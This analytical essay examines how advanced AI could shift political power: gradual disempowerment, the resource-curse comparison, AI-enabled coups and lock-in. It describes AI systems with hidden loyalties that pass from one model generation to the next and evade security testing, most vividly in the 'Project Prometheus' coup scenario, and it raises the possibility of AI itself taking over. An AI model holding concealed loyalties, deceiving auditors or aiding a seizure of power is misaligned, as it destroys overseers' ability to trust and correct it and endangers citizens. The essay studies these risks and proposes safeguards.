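Suppose a state has a yearly revenue of 100 units, 80 of them from taxes on wages. If half the workers strike for a year, the state loses 40 units, and most governments would concede a great deal to avoid that. Now suppose AI companies supply most of the revenue and taxes on wages supply only 20 units. The same strike would cost the state 10 units, which it could probably borrow.

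People can lose leverage without becoming poorer. If a state collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from wages, a strike that costs it 40 units takes away 40 per cent of its revenue. If AI raises revenue to 500 units and wages still supply 80, the same strike takes away only 8 per cent.

A strike can stop trains and close hospitals as well as reduce tax revenue, and a few strikers can sometimes do more damage than millions. If a thousand technicians keep the state's data centres running, they could threaten most of its revenue by walking out, at least until machines can do their jobs too. Automation might therefore concentrate leverage in a small group of workers before eliminating that leverage.

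### How the economy, culture and the state could drift

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that large institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people in order to function. The effect of that need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

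Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and about 60 per cent of output has gone to labour for over a century. Companies produce coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because they work. If AI is cheaper than staff, an employer who would rather keep her staff may lose business to one who replaces them. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes those jobs even easier to automate. If nothing replaces the lost wages, companies have less reason to produce what people want.

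Kulveit and colleagues draw on evolutionary theory to discuss culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and eventually consumed much of what circulates. People might still produce more art than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the states they live in. This is the most speculative part of their argument, and for now even AI-written songs need human listeners to earn money.

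Soldiers and police who come from the public may refuse orders, which limits how badly a government can treat people. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and the regime fell. Human soldiers are an unreliable check, since enough Chinese soldiers had obeyed orders to clear Tiananmen Square that June. Automated weapons and surveillance might remove this check altogether. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that officials will use AI to write laws too complicated for citizens to understand without AI.

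Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can do harm as easily as good, so the state can't be relied on to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct the state. Companies that profit from automation can lobby to protect it, for example. If the government instead taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they may read. Both measures make it more important that the state stays on the public's side, when it has less reason to do so.

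This shows only that correction could fail. One of the paper's own examples is the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, after researchers and campaigners had changed people's minds, but the restrictions came too late for millions of smokers.

### Comparing AI income with oil income

A rentier state is a country whose government lives largely on income such as oil sales instead of taxes on its people. Many such countries have done worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to have a similar effect on governments and companies that earn most of their income from it. A state that needs skilled workers has a selfish reason to pay for schools, and it would lose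 that reason if its income came from AI instead.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, argues that society as a whole would have less incentive to care about humans, while those who already held power would become more effective and harder to remove. It presents this as a bigger problem than inequality between rich and poor people.

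Oil stays in the ground until someone pumps it, but AI developers have to keep replacing their models, and competition may leave them little profit to tax. In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, the reply was that AI would create incentives similar to those created by oil, not that it would literally behave like a resource. This is reasonable, but the incentives exist only if somebody earns large profits from AI without needing many people. At present, the owners of scarce chips and data centres are more likely than developers to earn such profits.

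### Why rulers extended the vote

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and much of the new spending helped poorer people. It is puzzling that a rich elite would share power with people likely to tax it.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could also have calmed people with handouts, but people had little reason to believe the handouts would continue once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise of continued redistribution believable because it let people set taxes themselves.

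Invented numbers can illustrate their mathematical model. Suppose a revolution would be worth 5 units a year to a poor person, and the rich can hand over 10 units in any year when revolution threatens. If that happens one year in ten, the handouts average only 1 unit a year, so the poor would do better to revolt. The vote is worth 10 units every year, so granting it prevents the revolution. But if revolution threatens nine years in ten, the handouts average 9 units a year, and the rich can keep the peace without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which then had the most developed socialist party, built a welfare state instead of extending the vote.

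If AI surveillance made revolution hopeless, the elite in this model would offer neither handouts nor votes, which is consistent with the argument about lost leverage. But Acemoglu and Robinson assumed an elite that cares only about its own income, so the model can't show how much real elites care about anything else.

They also assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, because excluding people becomes difficult after political parties have formed. The model therefore helps explain how people gain the vote, but it can't be used to predict whether automation would make them lose it, which is what people in democracies would want to know. People's only leverage in the model is the threat of revolt, so it leaves out strikes.

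Historians also suggest that elites extended the vote because their values changed, because rival factions wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they consider the threat of revolution the major reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The more the other explanations matter, the better the chance that people could keep their rights after losing their leverage.

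### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil was linked to less democracy, after allowing for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years before. On a 0-to-10 democracy scale, a country as dependent on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria would score about 1.5 points lower because of oil alone. The effect was larger in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

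Other minerals had much the same effect as oil, but exports of food and other farm products didn't. This fits the argument about labour rather well, because farming employs many more people for each dollar of exports. But farming also brings governments less revenue that is easy to collect, which could also explain the difference.

Ross also looked for the reasons behind the effect. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17 per cent. Allowing for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. He called these results "suggestive, not conclusive". In a footnote, he reports that the effect was no longer significant when he compared each country only with itself over time, a method that removes lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial history.

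A decade later, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) made that kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. On this view, oil-rich dictatorships might have been dictatorships even without oil.

Andersen and Ross then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross think this changed because many governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

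Later work mostly supports them. Lall reached the same conclusion after correcting for missing data. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* reports that, 15 years after oil production peaked, democracy scores were about nine percentage points above their earlier trend. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of many studies and found a meaningful negative link between oil and democracy that varied a good deal with region and institutions. Some researchers still attribute the pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa.

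*The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, used data from 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 and found that dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway and Canada, for example, already had institutions that could control how politicians spent resource revenue.

### What the oil comparison can support

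The experience of oil-rich countries is reasonable evidence that a government can more easily ignore demands for democracy when it has plenty of income that doesn't come from its people. If income from AI works the same way, people in China or Saudi Arabia have more to worry about than people in Norway.

The danger also depends on who collects the money. Oil had no clear effect on democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits, and most governments today are in a similar position with AI. The Kenyan government, for example, can't fund itself from an American developer's profits. The comparison suggests that the danger is greatest where a state owns or heavily taxes its AI industry. This is a problem for advocates of public ownership. A government that shared in the profits would no longer have to rely on its people's taxes, so strong courts and elections would have to exist before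 the money arrived.

Someone who accepts *Gradual Disempowerment* could reply that oil has never replaced police officers, judges or programmers. Norway stayed democratic, but its people still worked and paid taxes. No government has yet been able to do without most of its people, so the evidence neither supports nor rules out the prediction that democracies would fail under those conditions.

### Votes, property and human work

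People who lose their jobs would still have their votes. Pensioners in rich countries mostly don't work, but politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions, so votes can give people leverage without labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI to advise them and draft laws. They don't really explain why voters with falling incomes wouldn't elect someone who promised to tax AI. The example of pensioners has limits too, because most voters have elderly relatives and expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how secure pensions would be if almost everyone needed one.

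People could also own part of the AI economy. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and a government could do the same with shares in AI companies. It would matter which assets people owned. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth. If a family's property grows by 3 per cent a year while the economy grows by 20 per cent, after ten years the family is a third richer, but its share of the economy has fallen by almost four-fifths. Shares in the fastest-growing companies would avoid this problem, but people would still need courts and police willing to protect their property.

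Human work may also stay valuable. Labour's share of the American economy remained near 60 per cent through the arrival of electricity and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI could eventually do the new tasks people move into. This depends on how far AI improves, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A shortage of chips could keep AI too expensive for many jobs, and patients may continue to prefer human nurses.

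Democracies can adapt, as they did to factories and mass unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and building faster, more representative democratic processes. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. A country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits may fall behind one that doesn't, so the limits would need international agreement. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

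### How far AI is from replacing workers

The premise about labour is still far from true. Most American adults now use AI, but using it at work is very different from losing a job to it. For instance, a newsroom that uses Claude to transcribe interviews still needs reporters.

Evidence of job losses from AI is mixed. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs had no comparable decline. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on Danish workers' pay or hours. Both studies came before the much more capable models of 2026, so they are better evidence of AI's early effects on work than of what it can do now.

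The American government still depends heavily on taxing workers. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in roughly four-fifths of federal revenue, although some of the income tax is paid on investment income. That share is close to the invented state's before automation, when wages supplied 80 of its 100 units.

Good employment figures would be only partly reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The argument is therefore harder to test, because both rising and falling wages can fit it. Labour's share of the economy is probably a better guide. If it stayed near 60 per cent for a decade after AI could do most office work, the argument would look much weaker.

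### A catastrophe that nobody decides on

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even without extinction, because humanity would permanently lose its potential. In the milder outcome they describe, people live comfortably but no longer influence what the economy produces or what governments do. In the worse one, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

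Either outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. Companies automate to survive, governments automate to keep up with their rivals, and customers buy the cheaper product. None of them may be breaking a law, which would leave no one to prosecute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent or event behind it.

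Whether losing power while living comfortably would be a catastrophe depends partly on one's values. Whether the loss would be permanent matters more to the argument, because people have recovered from very bad governments before. Those governments still needed human workers and soldiers, and they risked collapse if they couldn't meet people's basic needs. A government that didn't need human workers or soldiers could last much longer. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance of human extinction through this kind of gradual handover at 50 per cent. That is one person's judgement, and the evidence on oil and employment doesn't support so high a number.

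### What unions would recognise

Unions have long said that employers listen to workers because they need their labour. The AI Now Institute relies on much the same idea when it urges workers to organise. Neither would want to rely on a chief executive's goodwill, and both would be familiar with employers who automate a job and then tell the remaining staff that they could be next.

The AI Now Institute would probably disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about blame. The institute names companies and officials who could choose differently, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes pressures that would push almost anyone in their position to act the same way. Kulveit and colleagues also think much of the power could pass to AI systems instead of to a few rich people. Their argument depends on AI working very well, and the institute's doesn't.

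These differences matter less for what a union should do now. If AI does eventually replace most workers, a union's bargaining position will be strongest before that happens. The Writers Guild had the leverage to win limits on AI in 2023 because studios still couldn't make films without writers.

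## Could a small group use AI to seize power?

It is hard to see how a small group could use the AI of 2026 to take over a stable democracy, because it would need thousands of people to help or at least stand aside. That could change if AI systems did most of the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed only a few people. The argument is coherent, but it relies on technology that doesn't exist yet. One proponent puts the probability of such a takeover in the United States at 10 per cent, a figure he calls "very made up".

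### Why a coup needs people

The political scientist Naunihal Singh defines a coup attempt as an action by part of a country's military, police or security forces to overthrow the government. He counts an attempt as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week (Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). Between 1950 and 2000, four in five countries in sub-Saharan Africa and half of those in Asia had at least one attempt. Singh's *Seizing Power* counts 471 attempts worldwide, about half of which failed.

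Singh sees a coup as a coordination problem, in which each officer wants to end up on the same side as most of the others, according to Orbach (2017) in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. Few soldiers want a civil war, and an officer who backs the loser may face a firing squad. Singh rejects two older theories, one that treats a coup as a battle won by the stronger or better-organised side, and another that treats it as a kind of election in which officers back the side they agree with. Officers in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

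Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose an officer loses 10 points if he ends up on the losing side, and gains 2 points for backing the government, which he prefers. If the coup's chance of success is *p*, he does better to stay loyal as long as

$$2 - 10p > -10(1 - p)$$

which means as long as *p* is below 60 per cent. Above that, he should join a coup he dislikes. An officer with the opposite preference should abandon the plotters once he thinks their chance is below 40 per cent. Their politics decide what they do only between those two figures.

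What officers believe about one another can therefore matter more than which side has more tanks. In Moscow in 1991, the coup plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but his supporters convinced the army and the public that the coup had little backing. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey, and called off their attack on the parliament.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates conviction, partly because seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, some senior officers were inclined to support a coup until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered them to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. If Orbach is right, soldiers restrain plotters both because they worry about losing and because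 they have views about who may command them.

Coup leaders also need people's cooperation after they take power. Tom Davidson of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, cites a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he also describes executive coups, where an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader needs judges, officials and police officers to go along with him. Executive coups are a more realistic danger in established democracies, where military coups are very rare.

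### How AI could take their place

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for all these people. The paper considers systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and cyber attack, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It describes three dangers: AI workers loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

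A head of state could insist that military AI follow his orders, since he usually commands the armed forces already. In a crisis, the government might deploy such systems before anyone had worked out when they should refuse orders. A machine that always obeyed would not fear execution or need to guess what other machines would do, so the problem Singh describes would largely disappear.

Davidson thinks it might be enough for 10 per cent of the machines to be loyal to the group if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Doing nothing helps whoever moves first, even though it sounds like the cautious choice for a machine that can't determine what the law requires.

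An army of robots loyal to the president might be legal. Davidson thinks it would clearly violate the intention of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that it would violate the text, which was not written with robots in mind. If such an army were legal, a supplier whose contract included the "any lawful use" clause that Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted in every AI contract would have little basis for refusing to help.

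A system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the institution that uses it while secretly working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the leader of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a particular moment. When the report appeared in April 2025, such deception was crude, and a company would have struggled to hide it in a major product. Davidson and colleagues worry about a later stage, when AI systems build their own successors and few employees examine the work. A hidden loyalty could then pass from one generation of models to the next and eventually reach the military.

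A few people could also have the best AI to themselves. This would give them better advice and stronger cyber capabilities than anyone trying to stop them. It would also make the other two dangers worse. Outsiders with weaker AI would find it harder to detect a hidden loyalty, and a leader could ask his AI how to get loyal systems adopted.

### From a research project to a coup

The report's "Project Prometheus" scenario combines all three dangers. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development and the computing power for it under one authority, to build superintelligence to protect national security. The government gives the project's leader, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad powers.

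Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse what he is building. An AI adviser that only he can consult suggests preventing this by making every future system secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does this, and each generation of systems passes the loyalty on to the next.

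The new systems go through rigorous security tests. The testers find nothing, because no outside organisation has AI as good as the project's. The military then begins to use drones, tanks and communication networks that are all secretly loyal to Reeves.

When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House. The generals can't override the robots. Reeves declares himself head of state and promises a more rational form of government.

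The story is more believable because Reeves doesn't start out as a plotter. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible candidates would at first want much less power than they end up with. Some would act to prevent what they saw as a catastrophe, as Reeves does. But a story in which every safeguard fails can't show how likely that is. It depends on the AI remaining obedient through several generations, the military relying on a single source, and nobody having kept a working off-switch.

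### Where market concentration enters

Market concentration matters for some steps in the scenario but not others. Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration between AI projects, where few projects can build the best systems, from concentration within a project, where few people can direct those systems. The table applies that distinction to Reeves's coup.

| Step | What makes it possible | If several developers were equally good |
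|---|---|---|
| Reeves replaces his staff with AI | Concentration within the project | Could still happen |
| Testers miss the hidden loyalty | One project is far ahead of the others | Less likely, since rivals could build equally good tests |
| The military relies on his systems | It has one source of AI | Less likely, but only if the military buys from several developers |
| Generals can't override the robots | Poor command arrangements | Could still happen |

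A competitive market could therefore still leave a few insiders in control of one decisive system. A market with ten equal developers would be well below the American threshold for high concentration. But if the army bought the software for all its drones from one of the ten, that company's leaders would have far more power than a competition authority could tell from its 10 per cent market share.

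Davidson and colleagues expect AI development to become concentrated in fewer projects because training costs are rising, AI that does AI research could let one project get far ahead of the others, and governments may merge projects for security reasons. The first two factors hadn't produced a single dominant developer by 2026, and different developers were still taking the lead. A government merger could produce one much faster, and competition authorities would be unlikely to stop it.

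Power could become concentrated within a single AI project. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reason to let fewer employees use them without restrictions, but its chief executive may be able to demand an exception. AI could also replace researchers who now need access for their work, leaving even fewer people with it. Breaking up a large company would not prevent either change, and could leave several smaller companies, each controlled by one person.

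Market power plays a more direct role in another of the report's scenarios. A company automates its own research, replaces its employees and builds a huge industrial base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive uses the robots to make weapons and take over the capital. An antitrust remedy that works against an ordinary monopolist might come too late against a company like this.

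A dominant AI product could also help plotters inside the military. The report describes a scenario in which nearly all officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. Whoever controls the adviser could then make a coup appear to have already succeeded. The Turkish plotters couldn't do this with one television station, because people had other sources of information.

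### Restricted models in 2026

One of the conditions in the report already exists in a mild form. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, too dangerous to release publicly. It limited access to its own staff, a small number of customers and the members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that could use the model to strengthen their defences. The group included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

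So a private company decided who could use a capability that matters to national security and who could prepare for it. No law specified how Anthropic should choose. A hospital or foreign government outside the group had to rely on the members to fix the software it used before someone else built a similar model.

But access to Mythos was far from exclusive in the way that matters for a coup. Many employees had it, and so did large companies that compete with one another and would have no reason to help Anthropic's leaders take over the country. Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend giving powerful cyber capabilities first to those who protect critical systems. Open release would have reduced Anthropic's advantage, but it would also have helped criminals.

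The government could also override Anthropic's choices, as its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. This is reassuring to people who fear a coup by a company, but less so to people who fear a coup by a president, because an administration can quickly decide who may use the strongest models.

Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this typically gave employees a lead of some months over the public. At the current pace of progress, a lead of this length, like the four-month lag of open-weight models, is too short to let anyone overthrow a government. It would matter much more if AI research sped up greatly.

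The public also may not know what an unreleased model can do. When the report appeared, no American rule required companies to disclose this. California's SB 53 now requires some disclosure, but a company can describe its safety procedures without revealing how capable its newest model is.

Mythos makes the report's assumption about restricted access look more realistic, but it is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Nobody has shown that a major AI model is secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive, and no country has replaced most of its soldiers with machines. Hacking military robots can't produce a coup until the military has enough of them to affect the outcome.

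### Would the AI obey?

A would-be dictator who uses AI systems that don't reliably do what he wants could end up helping them take over instead. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours (which advises people on careers that address global problems), suggests that fear of this could deter some people from trying to seize power.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, made a stronger version of the argument to Davidson. If a company builds a model that hides its true loyalty from everyone else, the company should wonder whether the model is hiding something from it too. Even a chief executive who was 95 per cent sure of the model's loyalty would be accepting a one-in-20 chance of handing power to a machine. That would be a strange gamble for the heads of AI companies, who already have comfortable lives.

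Davidson replied that a company could train the model to pass the tests that outsiders use, then check it with better tests kept secret from it. He also expects people to be able to build a hidden loyalty into an AI before an AI could invent and conceal one by itself, because a large research effort can achieve more than a model working alone.

He accepted part of Filan's argument, however. A coup plotter would need to spread the AI through the military faster than a cautious company would, and anyone worried about losing control of it would hesitate to do that. But companies that aren't very worried may spread it widely anyway, and then a plotter wouldn't have to take much additional risk.

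This objection holds only if the leader knows or suspects that the AI is unreliable. If he wrongly trusts it, he will give it control of weapons, remove the officials who might restrain it and weaken the courts. Davidson says that such a leader would make it easier for the AI itself to take over. The coup might succeed for a while before the AI turned on him. People who worry about concentrated power and people who worry about loss of control therefore share an interest in preventing such a coup, even if they disagree about who would end up in charge.

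### Could rivals or institutions stop it?

Rivals have usually caught up with the leading AI developer within months. If that continues, they could check its models for hidden loyalties and help the government defend itself. Davidson and colleagues reply that the leading developer might use its advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. Nobody yet knows whether these tactics would make its lead last.

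Competition does much less to stop a president who openly demands loyal AI systems. An opposition party might have an equally good model, but it can't install that model on the government's drones. The same goes for a government agency that replaces its staff with AI. Outsiders could use another model to show that the agency was breaking the law, but that model couldn't block an order by refusing to carry it out, as a human official can.

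Institutions could also resist a takeover in other ways. Armies already worry about spies and sabotage, and they test what they buy. Davidson admits that his example of one robot replacing one soldier is simplified. A real military would use hundreds of different systems built by many contractors, and a plotter might find it very hard to make them all obey. He considers this a serious obstacle to a coup by a company, since the company would have to keep its plans secret for years. A single employee who later found evidence in an old model or its training data could expose the plot.

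A president can act openly, so he has fewer technical problems, but he faces more political ones because courts, legislators, officers and voters would have time to object. In 2026 the courts gave Anthropic a partial victory over an administration that tried to punish it, which suggests that American institutions can still restrain a president. That dispute was about a contract, though, and judges would find it harder to restrain a president during a war, when he could say that delay would lead to deaths.

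The biggest uncertainty is how capable AI will become. Davidson and colleagues wrote that coup risk would increase notably only if AI became far more capable than anything available in April 2025. Mythos suggests that cyber capabilities have moved a good way in that direction. But a coup also requires someone to build and deploy machines that can do the physical work of soldiers, which takes factories and years of purchasing as well as software. AI might also turn out to be only slightly better than people at political strategy, where experiments are slow and opponents adapt.

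Forecasts of when AI could replace people vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When the question was about automating all occupations, the date was 2116. The two questions sound almost the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart, so neither date is very reliable.

### How likely is it?

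Davidson told the AXRP podcast that he put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, but he did not say by when. He said this was roughly the same as his estimate for a takeover by AI.

He thinks it fairly likely that a very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI, that the government could take control of how they use it, and that the people in charge will want somewhat more power than they have. He is less sure that any of them would do something as extreme as building a hidden loyalty into the AI, or that the plan would work, and he suggested a probability of 40 per cent for each. Multiplying these gives 16 per cent, and some doubt about the earlier conditions would lower the result to about 10 per cent.

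The result depends heavily on these guesses. It would be 4 per cent if each step had a 20 per cent chance, and 36 per cent if each had a 60 per cent chance. Davidson also wondered whether his figure was too low, because a company and a president are two separate routes to a coup.

Past coups are little help in choosing between these numbers. Armies often staged coups in poor or unstable countries, but coups in mature democracies are too rare for anyone to estimate a reliable rate. Singh's data also include only actions by state forces, so a company that attacked the government with its own robots wouldn't count as a coup. The 10 per cent is best read as one informed person's judgement that the danger is too large to ignore.

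He considers autocracies such as China and Russia more at risk, because their leaders have already removed many of the checks that an American president would have to overcome. AI would let those leaders do without some of the officials and soldiers they still depend on.

### Power without a coup

A few people could also come to make most decisions without seizing power. The 80,000 Hours article describes a fictional company, Apex, that is the first to automate AI research. In this scenario, the US government then puts AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. The article and the coup report aren't independent sources, because Rose Hadshar wrote the article and co-wrote the report.

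Apex later seeks to merge with a competitor, which would give it 60 per cent of the country's AI computing power. The President proposes to block the merger. The council's AI models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse and a Chinese victory if he does, and he drops the proposal. Most citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger and are told that it is in the national interest.

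This is the clearest case in either work of market concentration leading to political power, and it does not require robots. But it depends on people trusting biased advice for years without noticing the bias, even though newspapers, foreign governments and the company's rivals would have reason to look for it. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined that elections would continue and voters would choose whoever offered them the most, while a handful of oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment.

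### Why such a regime could last

Dictatorships have always ended sooner or later. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could prevent this and create lock-in, an arrangement that later generations can't realistically undo. AI would have to block each of the usual ways dictatorships end, and each would require a different capability.

| How a dictatorship can end | How AI might prevent it | What this requires |
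|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | AI systems go on pursuing the ruler's goals | They stay faithful to those goals as newer systems replace them |
| His allies turn on him | AI does their jobs | It can replace even senior officials and generals |
| People strike or rebel | Machines do the work and the policing | The regime no longer needs most human labour |
| A foreign power defeats it | The regime dominates every other country | One country gets very far ahead in AI and stays there |

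The last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. A coup in one country would leave other governments in place, some of them with nuclear weapons. Davidson and colleagues think that a country with a large lead in AI might overcome even this obstacle, through new weapons or much faster economic growth. 80,000 Hours is more cautious and says that a group that seized one institution could still be far from making every important decision in the world.

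A regime could also last a long time without dominating the world. If its rivals found it too dangerous to attack, they might agree to leave it alone. That would be a disaster for its own citizens, though people elsewhere could still live differently.

The ruler's character would matter a great deal, because nobody could remove him. 80,000 Hours worries that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to be cruel or selfish. It mentions the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979. Even a well-meaning ruler could make his moral mistakes permanent, as the Romans might have done with slavery if they had held such power.

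On the more hopeful side, a completely secure ruler would have less reason to torture opponents or censor newspapers, and AI might produce so much wealth that he could make everyone rich at little cost to himself. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this very convincing, since people would still depend entirely on his goodwill.

### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies and governments to agree on rules before anyone can benefit from breaking them. They say AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty into an AI system. They also say that no single person should be able to command enough military machines to stage a coup, and that the military should use AI from several independent developers. Companies would write some of these rules into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and others into their contracts with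 governments.

To check whether the rules work, Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties in a model, with access to its training data and internal workings. They also want security that holds even against the company's own chief executive, although most security systems are designed on the assumption that the person in charge can be trusted. Whistleblowers would have legal protection.

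Finally, Davidson and colleagues want more people to have access to strong AI and information about it. They would share tools for strategy and analysis widely, and give legislators from every major party, auditors and many employees access to capabilities that are too dangerous to release to the public. They oppose merging AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

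A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. The paper replies that most people who would like more power aren't determined plotters and would act only if an easy opportunity came up. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to support the rules, because none of them knows who would win a struggle for control. This is plausible, and much the same reasoning has helped keep rival politicians loyal to constitutions, but it would no longer hold once someone felt sure of winning.

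Requiring AI systems to obey the law is also an incomplete safeguard. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because some British subjects broke the law. If every government AI system enforced today's law perfectly, a bad law or an unjust border might become almost impossible to change. Davidson conceded that even a carefully designed rule could lock in too much. Without such a rule, though, somebody would still have to decide whom the systems should obey when a president and a court disagree.

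Some safeguards against one group could help another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power but could make it easier for officials to do so. Publicity could also give ambitious people ideas or persuade them to act before their rivals do. 80,000 Hours therefore favours work that plotters would struggle to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, over detailed descriptions of how a coup might happen.

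## Would spreading control of AI make catastrophe less likely?

Spreading control of AI would make it harder for one person, company or government to abuse it, but it could also make developers race harder and put dangerous systems in more hands. Nobody can estimate these risks well enough to say how many developers would be safest. Outsiders can check a developer without developing AI, however, so some protection against abuse is possible without adding developers.

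### Three developers or twenty

Suppose each independent developer has a 1 per cent chance every year of causing a catastrophe, through an accident or because somebody misuses its models. The chance that *n* developers cause at least one catastrophe in a year is then

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 3 per cent with three developers and 18 per cent with twenty. Over ten years it is 26 per cent with three and 87 per cent with twenty, so a single developer looks safest.

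But a sole developer could also abuse its power, and would have no rivals to stop it. The table adds invented yearly probabilities of such abuse.

| Developers | Accident or misuse | Abuse of power | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.1% | 18% |

On these assumptions, three developers are the safest choice. This result depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent yearly chance that a lone developer would abuse its power. Even if rivals never abused their power, three would be safer than one developer only if the lone developer's yearly chance of abuse was above 2 per cent. For twenty rivals, it would have to be above 17 per cent. Tom Davidson's 10 per cent estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States can't be used to set this figure, because he gave no time limit and wasn't describing a world with one developer.

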